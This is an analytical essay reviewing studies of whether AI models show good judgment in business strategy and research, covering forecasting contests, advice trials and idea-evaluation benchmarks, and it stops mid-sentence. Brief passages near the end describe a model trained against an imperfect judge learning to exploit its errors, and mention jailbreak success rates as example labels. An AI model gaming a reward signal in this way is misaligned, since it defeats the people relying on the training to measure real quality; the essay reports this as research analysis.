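AI models from 2025 were better than experienced managers at predicting which new products would attract money. It is much less clear whether people do better when they follow an AI model's advice. The main field trial to measure this used GPT-4 in 2023 and found no detectable benefit on average. Other studies mostly measure how good a plan looks rather than how well it works.

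Strategic advice combines three jobs. Take a furniture maker whose sales are falling and who is thinking of opening a second shop.

- *Prediction* means judging how well each option would do, such as whether a shop in Leeds would outsell one in York.
- *Framing* means working out what the problem is. Perhaps customers now buy furniture online, in which case neither city is the answer.
- *Recommendation* means proposing a course of action that works when the owner follows it.

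Feedback gets weaker from prediction to framing to recommendation. An adviser can make hundreds of predictions about other people's shops and learn within a year or so which were right. No outcome directly shows whether the adviser framed a decision well, although hindsight sometimes shows which facts mattered. A recommendation has a result only if the owner acts on it. That result depends on luck, the owner's skill and any mistakes in the prediction and framing, as well as on the quality of the advice, and nobody sees how the rejected option would have turned out.

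### Predicting which ventures will raise money

The most direct test of prediction comes from Kickstarter, a website where members of the public pay towards new products in advance. Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026), in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, ran a contest on 30 American technology projects in the autumn of 2025, while the projects were still raising money:

1. GPT-5 turned each project's page into an anonymous summary of about 500 words, leaving out how much the project had raised so far.
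2. Each of 19 AI models compared every project with every other in both orders, which makes 30 × 29 = 870 comparisons. For each pair, the model wrote about 300 words of analysis and then named the project that would raise more.
3. The number of comparisons a project won decided its place in the model's ranking.
4. A group of 346 managers shared the same 870 comparisons, with three each. Three investors, all current or recent MBA students, ranked the 30 projects on paper and on camera, without any technology.
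5. The researchers put all the forecasts in a public archive before they knew the results.

Their main measure was Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and averages 0 for random ones. If there are no ties, it equals

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the gap between a project's predicted and actual places and $n$ is the number of projects. The formula also lets us turn each correlation back into a typical error (the root mean square of the gaps), which is easier to picture.

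| Forecaster | Rank correlation | Typical error, in places out of 30 | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.74 | 6 | 79% |
| Best investor | 0.45 | 9 | 67% |
| Managers combined | 0.19 | 11 | 56% |
| Weakest investor | 0.04 | 12 | 52% |
| Random order | 0 | 12 | 50% |

Gemini's lead over the managers is clear (p = 0.001). Its lead over the best investor is less certain (p = 0.063), and three investors are too few to show how well good investors can forecast. In a second round with 26 new projects and no human forecasters, Gemini scored 0.63.

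The managers did much better at catching the few big successes, which is closer to what investors care about. Their top five picks raised 85% as much as the true top five, about the same as the picks of many of the strong models, while the best investor's picks raised 50% as much. But two projects raised 78% of the true top five's money, so a forecaster's score on this measure depends mostly on whether it picked both.

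Some of the success may also have required little strategic insight. In the paper's list of projects, the eight that raised the most were all physical products, and none of the 17 apps, websites and other software projects raised more than $15,600. Someone who always picked a physical product over software, and tossed a coin when both were the same kind, would have ordered about 69% of the pairs correctly, slightly more than the best investor. The rule can only be found by looking at the results, but it also orders about 67% of the pairs correctly in the second round. Gemini did too well in the first round for this rule alone to explain its score.

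Csaszar and colleagues then tried combining people with AI. Averaging the best investor's ranking with Gemini's lowered the correlation from 0.74 to 0.67. Averaging often improves forecasts, but here it gave a much weaker ranking the same weight as Gemini's. This is a good reason not to give a worse forecaster equal weight. The result doesn't show what would happen if an investor read Gemini's analysis, corrected a factual mistake and left the rest alone.

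Differences between the models give some support to the view that judgment improves with general capability. Models with higher scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert-level academic questions, tended to predict better, and these scores accounted for about a third of the variation in accuracy. Scores on a coding test and a broad knowledge test didn't reliably predict accuracy. However, two of Anthropic's Claude models came near the bottom of the AI ranking despite strong scores on most common tests, and Google's smallest Gemma model beat its largest. The 19 models also come from only six developers, so their results are not fully independent.

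### What fundraising leaves out

A Kickstarter total doesn't show whether the company later delivered the product, made a profit or survived. Csaszar and colleagues acknowledge that it also leaves out competition between companies and long-run changes in technology.

The total also partly measures persuasion. Backers decide after reading a pitch, and the models predicted those decisions from a summary of the pitch. A model could predict them well by knowing what people find appealing, without knowing whether the product is any good.

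Some strategy scholars think that predictions like these miss the most important part of strategy. Felin and Zenger, whom Csaszar and colleagues quote, argue that innovative strategies depend more on new, well-reasoned theories than on analysing numbers. These critics think a model trained on existing writing can recombine old ideas but can't come up with the theory that shows which facts matter. Others point out that companies often face Knightian uncertainty, where nobody can know the probabilities, or that executives rely on knowledge from practice that they can't fully write down.

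Csaszar and colleagues reply that the models beat people on projects that didn't exist when the models were trained, so the models can't have memorized the results. But a modular vacuum cleaner (one of the two biggest successes) resembles many earlier gadgets, and predicting how the public will respond to it is very different from inventing a new kind of business. The researchers concede that standard summaries and quick results may not test the abilities the critics have in mind. They claim only that AI is better at evaluating options that someone else has already described.

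Business simulations come closer to testing planning, because each decision changes what the player faces next. Csaszar and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Allen and McDonald in which AI models outperformed people in simplified simulations with clear payoffs. *Can LLMs Be CEOs?* (2026) cites the same study and one other as evidence that models write coherent strategies but struggle to adapt to change, respond to competitors and find a distinctive position. Both descriptions may be right, since a model can adapt poorly and still outperform most people.

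Developers could also use simulations for training. Csaszar and colleagues imagine "market engines" in which models would practise competing, much as robots learn to move in simulation before they enter the real world. This would give developers quick feedback, which real strategy lacks, but the feedback would reflect only the rules they had written into the simulation. Nobody knows the laws of competition nearly as well as physicists know the laws of motion that robot simulators rely on, so a model might learn strategies that work only in the simulator.

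### Finding the right problem

Accurate predictions don't help if an adviser is answering the wrong question. Ethan Fast tested how well OpenAI's GPT-5.4 frames questions by having it write many candidate theses on open questions about AI. He found that the model tended to identify the right factors but frame the question wrongly. In the furniture maker's case, an adviser making this mistake would describe rents, rivals and online sales accurately but wrongly treat the choice of city as the question.

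Fast's finding depends on his judgment alone of what the right frame was. Because the questions were open, no outcome could show whether he was right, and he might have judged a good frame wrong because it differed from his own. We also can't tell whether other readers would have agreed with him. A stronger test would have several experts judge a mix of theses by the model and by people, without knowing who wrote which. Until someone does this, his result is best treated as a plausible hypothesis about what is difficult for models.

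A larger study suggests that models pay too little attention to the particular case. In *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got “Trendslop” in Return*, Romasanta, Thomas and Levina (2026) made seven leading models choose between opposing strategies. The models mostly made the same fashionable choices. They preferred distinctive products over low costs, long-term over short-term performance, and using AI to help workers over using it to replace them.

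The researchers then ran over 15,000 trials to see whether better instructions would help ChatGPT-5. They asked it to weigh pros and cons, told it to imagine it was the manager, and promised it a reward. On distinctive products and helping workers, the share of fashionable answers fell by less than 2% whatever they tried. On the other five choices, the answers moved by 22% on average, but mostly because the researchers swapped the order of the options. In over 15,000 further trials, they described different kinds of company, sometimes in detail. This moved the answers by an average of 11%, and not always away from the fashionable choice.

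These models clearly have strong habits, but their advice may still be good. Romasanta and colleagues treat an even split as neutral, but a good adviser would recommend distinctive products more than half the time if that strategy suits most companies. Knowing that a company is a bank or a builder may also give little reason to prefer low costs. A more informative test would compare the recommendations for pairs of cases that differ in one decisive fact, such as whether the company can produce far more cheaply than its rivals. The effect of option order is harder to defend, because no company's best strategy depends on which option the question mentions first.

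When ChatGPT did not have to choose between offering something distinctive and having the lowest costs, it often recommended both. Romasanta and colleagues call this the "hybrid trap" because the two strategies require conflicting abilities, and a company that attempts both may do neither well. Recommending both also makes the advice hard to evaluate later, because the adviser can claim to have suggested whichever strategy turns out to be right.

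### Advice that people acted on

To find out whether advice works, researchers have to give it to some people and not to others, then compare their outcomes. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial of this kind with 640 small business owners in Kenya. From May to November 2023, half could ask a GPT-4 assistant for advice over WhatsApp. The others received a standard business guide, according to the Innovation Growth Lab's record of the trial.

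On average, the assistant made no detectable difference to revenue or profit. But the later version in *Management Science*, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports that the effect depended on how well a business was doing at the start. Weaker businesses did nearly 10% worse because of the assistant, while stronger ones may have done over 15% better. The two groups of owners chose to carry out different suggestions, though they seem to have asked similar questions and received similar advice.

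So the same adviser can help one person and harm another. If the assistant gave both good and bad suggestions, owners had to tell them apart, and the struggling owners may have been worse at that. They may also have had less money to carry out the good suggestions, or been more willing to take risks.

In the Kickstarter study, by contrast, adding a person's judgment made the predictions worse. This is probably because the investors had only the same summaries as the models, whereas a Kenyan shopkeeper knows her customers, suppliers and street. People are more likely to improve on AI advice when they have information the model lacks, as they usually do when the advice is about their own business.

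The trial is weak evidence about current systems. GPT-4 is several generations old, and MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest* reports that 80% of the owners had never used generative AI before. The trial could rule out large benefits like those some other studies had reported, but not a small average benefit.

*Mapping AI into Production*, by Hyunjin Kim, Dahyeon Kim and Rembrand Koning (2026), reports a field experiment with 515 fast-growing startups. The researchers told some of the startups how other firms had reorganised their work around AI, and those startups found 44% more uses for it. Koning also worked on the Kenyan trial, but this newer experiment tested information about using AI rather than advice from AI. It does show that researchers can run randomised experiments on decisions made by hundreds of real companies.

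### Why persuasive advice looks like good advice

People have to judge strategic advice before they see its results, perhaps years before. At that point they can tell whether a plan is clear, confident and well organised, and language models became good at writing such plans early on. In *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making*, Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim (2024) had GPT-3.5 write its own version of each of 309 business plans from a European startup accelerator. When 250 evaluators compared plans, the AI versions attracted at least as much investor interest as the plans of entrepreneurs the accelerator had admitted.

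Although GPT-4 was a stronger model, it produced no detectable average gain when Kenyan business owners could act on its advice. The two studies are too different to compare strictly, but their results fit the view that AI improves where it gets feedback, and so would learn to write persuasive plans before successful ones.

Researchers still commonly have judges score plans. *Improving Entrepreneurial Skills by Practicing with AI* (2026) reports that students who practised with an AI tool called Vantage scored 67.6% on their final business plans, compared with 60.5% for students who didn't (p = 0.047, 52 students). We can't tell from the scores whether the practice improved their thinking about business or taught them what markers like to read.

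Csaszar and colleagues consider it an advantage that the models explained each choice before making it, because others can examine and dispute the explanation. But Gemini put about one pair in five in the wrong order, and a manager who read only its analysis might have found it hard to tell which ones, because the instructions called for the same amount of analysis every time.

The fact that people follow advice doesn't show that it is good either. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) describes an experiment that measures reliance by comparing people's forecasts before and after they see advice. A common formula for this is

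$$w = \frac{\text{final forecast} - \text{first forecast}}{\text{advice} - \text{first forecast}}$$

Suppose a manager expects to sell 40 sofas, an AI model predicts 60, and the manager settles on 55. The manager has moved three quarters of the way to the advice, so $w = 0.75$. If the shop then sells 45, the advice has doubled the manager's error from 5 to 10. A study that measured only $w$ would find the advice very influential but miss that it made the forecast worse.

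Medicine provides an example of AI influencing people without a clear benefit. In the field experiment reported in *Directional AI Advice* (2026), patients with access to a chatbot were less satisfied with their care and less inclined to follow medical advice. Their reluctance could spare them unnecessary treatment or lead them to refuse treatment they need, and the paper doesn't estimate which effect is larger.

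Persuasive advice can also bring about its own success. A plan that impresses investors brings in money, which may keep a company alive while a rival with a wiser but duller plan fails. The company's survival would then seem to confirm that the plan was good, much as the typhoid doctor's patients seemed to confirm his diagnoses.

### What a convincing trial would need

To separate persuasiveness from quality, researchers would have to vary them independently. They could collect recommendations from AI models and human consultants, then have one editor write a plain and a polished version of each. They would randomly assign the versions to companies, ask the owners how convincing they found the advice, and measure profits and survival a few years later. If polish raised the owners' ratings but not their profits, the ratings would be a poor guide to quality. If companies with plain AI advice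 did better than those with plain human advice, persuasive writing couldn't easily explain the difference.

Such a trial would need many companies because luck strongly affects each result. Suppose 60% of companies succeed with good advice and 50% with ordinary advice. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need nearly 400 companies in each group, even if every company followed its advice.

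In practice, many companies wouldn't follow the advice. Only 17% of the patients who had access to the medical chatbot used it. If half the companies ignored the good advice and did no better than the ordinary group, the difference in success rates would shrink from ten percentage points to five, and each group would need about 1,600 companies to detect it. Researchers could look only at the companies that followed the advice, but those might be better run to begin with.

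The AI models would also be long out of date by the time the results came in. A retail chain with hundreds of similar shops could get results sooner by randomly assigning AI and human recommendations on prices or staffing to different shops and comparing sales a few weeks later. But a chain makes these decisions all the time, so success with them would be only weak evidence about one-off decisions, such as whether to merge with a rival.

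## Research taste: choosing what is worth studying

Research taste is easier to test than business judgment, because an experiment can often show within weeks whether an idea works. AI systems trained on past results may already be better than experts at picking the more successful of two ideas. In comparisons made in 2026, models were clearly worse than people at proposing ideas, though none of the models tested was among the strongest of the time. There is very little independent evidence that any AI system can direct a research project well.

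Suppose a doctoral student wants to stop chatbots from inventing references. She has thought of two methods and has time to try one. A supervisor with good taste might pick the better method, or propose a third that beats both. Months later, the supervisor might also notice that an odd result matters more than the original question and tell her to study that instead. Picking is the easiest of these skills to check, proposing is harder, and directing is the hardest. An experiment can settle which of two methods works better, but judging a proposal means comparing it with ideas that nobody wrote down, and nobody can know how the project would have gone if the supervisor had directed it differently.

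### Picking the better of two ideas

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), Wen, Si and colleagues collected pairs of methods from AI conference papers and tested who could tell which method had done better in experiments. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs and gave it a program that searched older papers for related findings. They tested this system on 1,585 other pairs, each with at least one method published after the model's training data ended in June 2024. The descriptions of the methods left out all results.

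The following example, with invented success rates, shows how an experiment becomes a training label. A paper compares two methods for jailbreaking a chatbot (getting it to break its safety rules) on three benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Method A | Method B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 62% | 55% | A |
| Second | 48% | 53% | B |
| Third | 71% | 60% | A |

Wen and colleagues would label A the better idea because it wins on two benchmarks out of three. They threw out ties and pairs with fewer than three benchmarks, and they compared methods only within a single paper, since different papers may use different settings. A language model extracted the results, and people checked the test pairs. The most common mistake was misjudging whether a higher score was better. For example, a high success rate for jailbreaks is good in a paper about attacks but bad in one about defences. Over four rounds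 of checking, the share of labels that people found to be wrong fell from 11% to 2.5%.

*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) used public leaderboards instead and gave each benchmark its own label. Under this rule, the invented pair would produce two labels favoring A and one favoring B. This keeps information that a majority vote loses, because which idea is better can depend on the goal. For example, a method called the Efficient Audio Transformer held the record on one test of sound classification, but on another it scored 96% when the best method scored 99.1%. Neither rule records whether a goal, such as a better jailbreak, was worth pursuing, so a model could learn to pick winners perfectly without learning to judge that.

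Wen and colleagues compared their system with 25 researchers on 45 pairs from natural-language processing, the study of how computers handle language. Five researchers judged each pair and spent about nine minutes on it. Their majority verdict was right on 22 pairs (48.9%), and the system was right on 29 (64.4%). Counting only the researcher who turned out to be best on each topic raises the human score to 27.

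With 45 pairs, chance typically moves a score by about seven percentage points, so the system's lead over the best researchers could easily be luck. Its lead over the majority is more convincing, but the majority did no better than chance, so beating it is a low standard, much like beating the clinicians in the review that Kahneman and Klein cite. The experts also worked from short summaries, without the pilot experiments that researchers often run before they commit to an idea.

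Wen and colleagues also tested the system on unpublished ideas, which it couldn't have seen in training. Researchers in an earlier study had spent over 100 hours on average carrying out each idea. The system picked the more successful idea in 21 of 33 pairs (63.6%). Random guessing would get at least 21 right about one time in twelve, so this is encouraging but weak evidence.

### Whether the skill came from training

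On the full set of 1,585 pairs, GPT-4.1 scored about 52% before fine-tuning and 77% afterwards. Other leading models of the time also scored close to 50% without fine-tuning, even when they could search the same papers. This looks like strong support for the view that AI progresses where feedback is available, since tables of results provide thousands of pairs with known winners.

The untrained scores are a little misleading, though. Wen and colleagues asked about every pair twice, with the ideas in both orders, and marked the model wrong if its answers conflicted. A model that guessed at random each time would score 25%, so a score of 52% may include some real skill. Mule and colleagues applied the same rule to GPT-5, a newer model, which scored 61.1% without special training. On the pairs where its two answers agreed, it was right 69% of the time.

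General capability also affected how much a model learned. Training on the same pairs raised GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much older model, only from 45% to about 54%. Wen and colleagues suspect that GPT-4.1 gained more because it reasons better and knows more recent research. If so, feedback brought out the skill only in a model that was already capable enough to use it.

Mule and colleagues' trained model is far smaller, with 8 billion parameters, yet it scored 77.1% on leaderboards from natural-language processing. GPT-5 scored lower, even when given three worked examples. But on leaderboards from other fields, such as speech synthesis and chemistry, the small model scored 45.7% and GPT-5 scored 46.0%. The small model's best variant reached 49.1%. The small model therefore seems to have learned mostly which methods do best on language benchmarks. Its skill did carry over somewhat to other people's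 data, as one variant scored 67.5% on Wen and colleagues' pairs without training on them.

Part of the small model's success also came from preferring newer ideas. It was right in 84.9% of cases where the newer idea had won and 69.7% of cases where the older one had. Mule and colleagues defend this preference as a sensible lesson about scientific progress, because newer methods usually beat older ones. But the preference can't help a researcher choose between two ideas that nobody has tried yet. When both ideas came from the same year, the model scored 65.4%, which is probably a better estimate of its taste.

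Wen and colleagues searched for similar shortcuts in their own system and found fewer. Adding a famous laboratory's name to the losing idea did not lead the system to pick it, and complicated mathematics influenced the system less than it influenced the experts. The system did slightly favour longer and more complex ideas.

Neither group got much benefit from training models to explain their choices. GPT-4.1's score stayed near 48% when Wen and colleagues trained it on its own written reasoning. In one of Mule and colleagues' runs, the model learned to skip the reasoning and give only an answer, and its rewards recovered to roughly their earlier level. Answering without stated reasons resembles the expert intuition Kahneman and Klein describe, which people may not be able to put into words. Such a model would be little help to a researcher who wanted to know why an idea would fail.

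If beating the experts in Wen and colleagues' study counts as parity, AI systems reached it in 2025, the same year as the Olympiad result. AI progress in this narrow skill would then hardly have lagged behind progress in mathematics.

### Proposing what researchers go on to study

Testing whether a model has good ideas of its own is harder, because nobody has a list of the best ones. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used what researchers did next as a substitute. Six language models searched the literature up to the end of 2025 in four areas of AI research and wrote more than 90,000 research proposals in total. Zhong and colleagues compared these proposals with about 11,600 papers that appeared in the same areas between January and August 2026.

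They made two comparisons:

- *Citation matching* measures how far the proposals and the papers draw on the same earlier work.
- *Idea matching* splits each document into five parts, namely the type of contribution, the problem, the motivation, the approach and the research plan. An LLM judge then decides which parts of each human paper have a counterpart among the proposals.

Unusual agreement counts for more in idea matching. If a fraction $p$ of human papers share some part with another human paper, that part gets the weight

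$$w = -\log_2 p$$

In research on machine-learning systems, 28% of papers shared their problem with another paper, but only 4% shared their approach. A matching problem therefore has a weight of 1.8, and a matching approach has a weight of 4.6, about two and a half times as much.

On average, the models reached about 26% of the human level on citation matching and 18% on idea matching. The human level is low because researchers mostly do different things. When Zhong and colleagues scored the 2026 papers against each other, the papers matched on about 12% of the weighted parts, compared with about 2% for the AI proposals.

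Zhong and colleagues conclude that models find the directions a field is pursuing but rarely the concrete approaches. For instance, some language models consist of many sub-networks called experts, and fetching the right expert from storage is slow. A 2026 paper retrained the component that chooses experts so it would favour recently used ones. One AI proposal addressed the same problem by trying to predict which experts the model would need next, without changing the model.

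The evidence for this conclusion is mixed. In automated research, one model's proposals covered nearly all the tasks and methods that the human papers used but only about half of the combinations, which supports the conclusion. But Llama 4 Scout, the model that matched the most human ideas, reached roughly a third of the human level on problems, approaches and plans alike, so its approaches were no weaker than the rest.

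The human researchers also had an advantage, because they could read each other's work during 2026, while the AI systems could cite nothing after 2025. Zhong and colleagues enlarged some sets of AI proposals by up to 17 times, and the scores levelled off well below the human level, so a smaller number of proposals doesn't explain the gap. The models don't seem to have reproduced ideas from 2026 papers in their training data, since the two trained before 2026 matched more human ideas than the four newer ones. The main limitation is that all six models were lighter or less capable than the leading models of autumn 2026.

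### Vague ideas and surprising ones

A similar study appears to show that models anticipate research very well. In *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave models the recent literature on 52 topics and asked for five ideas at a time. They counted an attempt as successful if at least one of the five ideas matched a paper from roughly the next three months. GPT-4.1 succeeded 76% of the time when given a summary of recent papers, and Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model, succeeded 95% of the time.

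Zhong and colleagues measured how much of the human research the models had thought of, while Li and colleagues measured how often researchers did something the models had suggested. Vague ideas do much better on the second test. For example, a prediction that researchers will make medical imaging more reliable is almost certain to come true. When Li and colleagues had the forecasts assessed without reference to the outcomes, Qwen2.5's were broader than GPT-4.1's. They couldn't work out how much of Qwen2.5's lead came from this breadth, but it is a good reason not to conclude that Qwen2.5, the smaller model, has better taste.

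*Priced Guidance* (Wen, Ma and Liang, 2026; a different Wen) measures how much help a model needs to reach a particular idea, which makes vagueness less useful. The model writes multiple-choice questions about a recent paper and assigns a probability to each answer. A second model, which is given the paper's main idea, picks the right answers. An answer to which the first model assigned probability $p$ counts as $-\log_2 p$ bits of help. If it assigned a 30% probability to the paper being about computer vision, and that was right, the answer counts as 1.74 bits. A very unlikely answer would count as many more.

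The total cost $K$ also puts a lower limit on the chance that the model would have had the idea without help:

$$P(\text{reaches the idea unaided}) \geq 2^{-K}$$

This holds because the model could have guessed at each answer according to its own probabilities, and would sometimes have guessed them all correctly.

Wen, Ma and Liang used 87 papers that had topped a daily popularity list on the website Hugging Face between May and September 2026. Claude Fable 5.1 did best, needing a median of 69.9 bits of help. This means its chance of reaching a typical idea unaided is at least about one in $10^{21}$, and it may be much higher. A researcher can also have plenty of good ideas without having the one in a given paper. The comparison between models is more useful. GLM 5.3, a weaker model, needed much more help (102.4 bits), as one would expect if taste improves with general capability. No human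 researcher played the game, so we don't know how far the models are from people.

### Conformity or merit

All three studies give higher scores to ideas that resemble what researchers did next. This may measure conformity rather than merit, because a field can spend a year following a fashion, and an original proposal might match nothing. Zhong and colleagues accept that a match doesn't make a proposal good, and they count weak 2026 papers as well as strong ones.

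Their own results support the objection. Eleven experienced reviewers rated 96 of the AI proposals and 96 of the human papers without knowing which was which. Llama 4 Scout had matched the most human ideas but got by far the lowest ratings, with an overall score of 22.5 out of 100. DeepSeek-V4-Flash matched very few human ideas and scored 46.9, close to the human papers' 49.5.

The reviewers also rated documents that had a counterpart on the other side separately from those that had none.

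| Documents | Overall rating | Feasibility | Expected success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human papers with a match | 50.0 | 74.5 | 69.0 |
| Human papers without a match | 49.0 | 76.3 | 72.4 |
| AI proposals with a match | 39.2 | 66.2 | 54.2 |
| AI proposals without a match | 37.9 | 61.5 | 46.6 |

Human papers without a match did about as well as the others, so being unusual doesn't make research bad. AI proposals did worse than human papers, with or without a match, and reviewers thought the AI proposals without a match were least likely to succeed. So the objection to the measure is valid, but most of the models' unusual proposals still seem to be weaker ideas rather than neglected good ones.

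The review has weaknesses too. Reviewers guessed that 86% of the AI proposals came from an AI, compared with 39% of the human papers, so dislike of AI writing could have lowered the scores. The reviewers also belong to the field whose fashions are in question, and they were predicting success rather than observing it. A proposal, like a business plan, can seem better than it is. Zhong and colleagues cite earlier work in which experts preferred models' ideas to people's, but the advantage shrank once researchers had carried the ideas out.

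The gap between the proposals and human papers was smallest in presentation (4 points) and largest in expected success (20 points). We would expect this pattern if developers have plenty of feedback on writing and little on research ideas.

Developers could try to fix this by combining the two skills. One model would write hundreds of proposals, and a second, trained on past results, would pick the best. Wen and colleagues suggest using their system this way or as a source of rewards in training, and Mule and colleagues suggest the same for theirs. But a system that is right two times in three is wrong a third of the time, and a model rewarded by it could learn to exploit those errors. Since Wen and colleagues' system slightly favours complex ideas, training against it might produce needlessly complicated proposals.

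### Directing a project

Directing research means deciding what to do next as results come in, and Bowkis and colleagues list it among the tasks that people supervise badly. In the clearest independent test, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave research questions from only two unpublished projects to agents running on Claude Opus 4.8. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers behind the original projects rejected both results.

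This fits the view that AI improves faster where feedback is clearer, because code either runs or fails, while no test that simple shows whether a study answers its question. The evidence comes from only two projects, though. The original researchers knew the questions better than anyone, but they may have favoured their own way of answering them. People also gave the agents their questions, so the test didn't cover choosing what to study, which is often the hardest part.

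The other evidence comes from AI companies' descriptions of their own work. Anthropic's automated researchers of August 2026 worked towards measurable targets, which turn part of research into a verifiable domain because the agents can try many approaches and keep whatever raises the score. Success would show that AI systems can search well for a solution. But somebody first had to decide that the score was worth raising and would still reflect the real goal after the agents had optimized hard for it, and much of the project's taste went into that decision.

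In September 2026 OpenAI reported that it had built an "automated research intern", which carries out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company added that "people still set our research priorities". This is also a self-report, but it's somewhat more credible than a boast because OpenAI is admitting a limit despite having good reasons to advertise its models. But it doesn't show that AI systems would set priorities badly. A company might keep those decisions for people because it wants someone to be accountable or doesn't yet trust its systems.

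If experts only accept or reject finished work, they may also miss steady progress. Finer scoring revealed such progress in the test of 12 models on one task, reproducing a 2018 experiment on debate as a way of supervising AI. In the experiment, a small network tries to identify a handwritten digit from only six pixels. Two players take turns choosing which pixels to reveal, one arguing for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one.

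The researcher who ran the test listed 14 requirements for a correct reproduction and gave each model three attempts. Graded as pass or fail, almost every attempt failed until GPT-5, and by GPT-5.6 all three succeeded. But the number of requirements that models met had been rising since GPT-3.5, about three years before the pass-or-fail results changed. GPT-3.5 could build the digit classifier but not the debate, and o1 was the first to build a working debate, in one of its three attempts.

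The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study could be at a similar stage, failing now but closer to success than earlier models, though we can't tell from two rejections. Counting the requirements an attempt meets can also mislead, because the last few may matter most. GPT-4.1 and o3 wrote code that looked mostly correct but contained subtle mistakes, such as a missing minus sign that made the lying player cooperate with the honest one. An attempt like that could meet most of the requirements and still produce a worthless experiment.

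The researcher could write the list because the experiment already existed. Nobody can list in advance everything that makes a new question worth a year's work, but reviewers could grade an agent's decisions, such as whether it noticed that its comparison was unfair or gave up on a failing method before it had used most of its budget. Grading successive models this way would show whether they were getting better at directing research, even while experts still rejected the final results.

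## Whether training on checkable tasks improves judgment elsewhere

Training a language model on mathematics improves its performance on some open-ended tasks, but less than training it on those tasks directly. In the most careful comparison so far, training on mathematics produced between 45% and 71% of the improvement from direct training, depending on the test. However, the open-ended tasks in that comparison were ordinary chatbot requests, and an LLM judged the answers. Nobody seems to have published an experiment in which experts judge the business plans, research ideas or philosophical arguments of a model trained on mathematics alone.

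In the spring of 2025, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner asked in *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026* where, beyond mathematics and code, developers can automatically grade answers to hard problems, and how much improvement on such tasks spills over into others. If a lot does, judgment should improve as general capability grows. If there is little spillover, each domain needs its own source of feedback, and progress depends on how many domains developers can find one for.

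Toner points out that a task can be easy to grade without having a single right answer. It is easy to check whether a poem fits set constraints, for example. (Checking whether the poem is any good is another matter.)

She guessed that developers would find automatic grading for a few more domains, and that models would then generalise well enough to need only hundreds or thousands of hand-picked examples in each of many other domains. This guess lies between the two views, and some later results fit it. Six thousand pairs of research ideas were enough to make GPT-4.1 much better at picking winners, and one author's books were enough to change what trained readers thought of GPT-4o's prose. In both cases a general model needed some feedback or examples from the domain, but not very much.

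Toner also gives a reason to expect spillover. Models that practise on mathematics and code seem to learn to notice mistakes and try again, and to break problems into smaller parts. These habits are useful almost everywhere, but they probably help less when nothing in the work reveals the mistake. A wrong step in algebra tends to produce a contradiction, while a wrong assumption in a business plan can go unnoticed until the money runs out.

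### The first reasoning models

OpenAI published early evidence in September 2024, when it introduced o1, the first widely used model trained at scale to reason before answering. *Learning to Reason with LLMs*, its announcement, reports that o1 solved 74% of the problems on the 2024 AIME with one attempt at each, compared with 12% for the older GPT-4o. OpenAI also asked people to compare answers from GPT-4o and an early version of o1 to difficult open-ended requests, without telling them which model had written which. They strongly preferred o1's answers in mathematics, programming and data analysis, but had little or no preference for them in personal writing and editing.

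This result fits the idea that progress follows feedback, but it has other possible explanations. GPT-4o had already been trained heavily on people's preferences, so writing had received feedback before o1 existed. The raters weren't literary experts, and general readers agree so little about prose that a real improvement could easily have gone unnoticed. OpenAI also never disclosed everything it trained o1 on. The comparison is now two years old and is mostly useful as history.

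### What a common factor can show

People who expect judgment to come with general capability can point to a different sort of evidence, which is that models that do well on one test tend to do well on most others. Researchers test for a common factor by collecting the scores of many models on many tests and calculating how strongly each pair of tests is correlated. Then they look for the single weighted average of the scores that accounts for as much as possible of the variation between models. If there are $k$ tests and each pair has the same correlation $r$, that average accounts for a share of

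$$\frac{1+(k-1)r}{k}$$

With ten tests and a correlation of 0.7, the share is 73%. If the tests were unrelated, it would be 10%.

David Ilić's *Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models* (2023) reports that a single factor accounted for 85% of the variation in test scores, in an analysis of 1,232 models from one public leaderboard and 88 from another. But the tests on those leaderboards had fixed right answers. None required a model to forecast an election, write a story, advise a company or propose an experiment, so the factor describes how well models do on that kind of fixed-answer test.

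General capability is less closely related to performance in the studies that do include judgment-heavy tasks. It only roughly predicted how models did in Csaszar and colleagues' fundraising contest and in Surge AI's ratings of writing.

Even a strong common factor wouldn't show that practice at mathematics improves judgment, because developers train each new model on more of everything. Suppose a company doubles both the mathematics and the fiction in its training every year. Its models will improve at both, and the two scores will be closely correlated even if practice at one doesn't improve the other. Toner mentions a real example, OpenAI's Deep Research, which searches the web and writes reports. It did well at something other than mathematics and code, but OpenAI had also trained it on browsing tasks, so an outsider can't tell how much of its skill carried over from mathematics and code.

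To measure transfer, researchers have to change one kind of training and hold the rest fixed. Only a few groups have done this, and they used small models.

### Training on mathematics alone

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained copies of the same model, Qwen3-14B-Base, only on mathematics. They trained one copy by reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers, and two others to imitate a larger model's worked solutions to the same problems.

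The researchers then gave them four tests that don't require much reasoning, such as answering questions about a passage and following instructions. The original model averaged 45.7%. The copy trained by reinforcement learning rose to 53.2%, while the two trained by imitation fell to 21.1% and 29.0%. So whether learning mathematics helps or harms a model's other abilities depends a lot on the training method. Reinforcement learning makes the model more likely to produce solutions it already sometimes writes, so it changes its other behaviour relatively little. Imitation trains the model to write like somebody else, and Huan and colleagues found that this changed its choice of words much more.

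They summarise transfer with an index, which divides the average relative improvement on other tests by the average relative improvement in mathematics:

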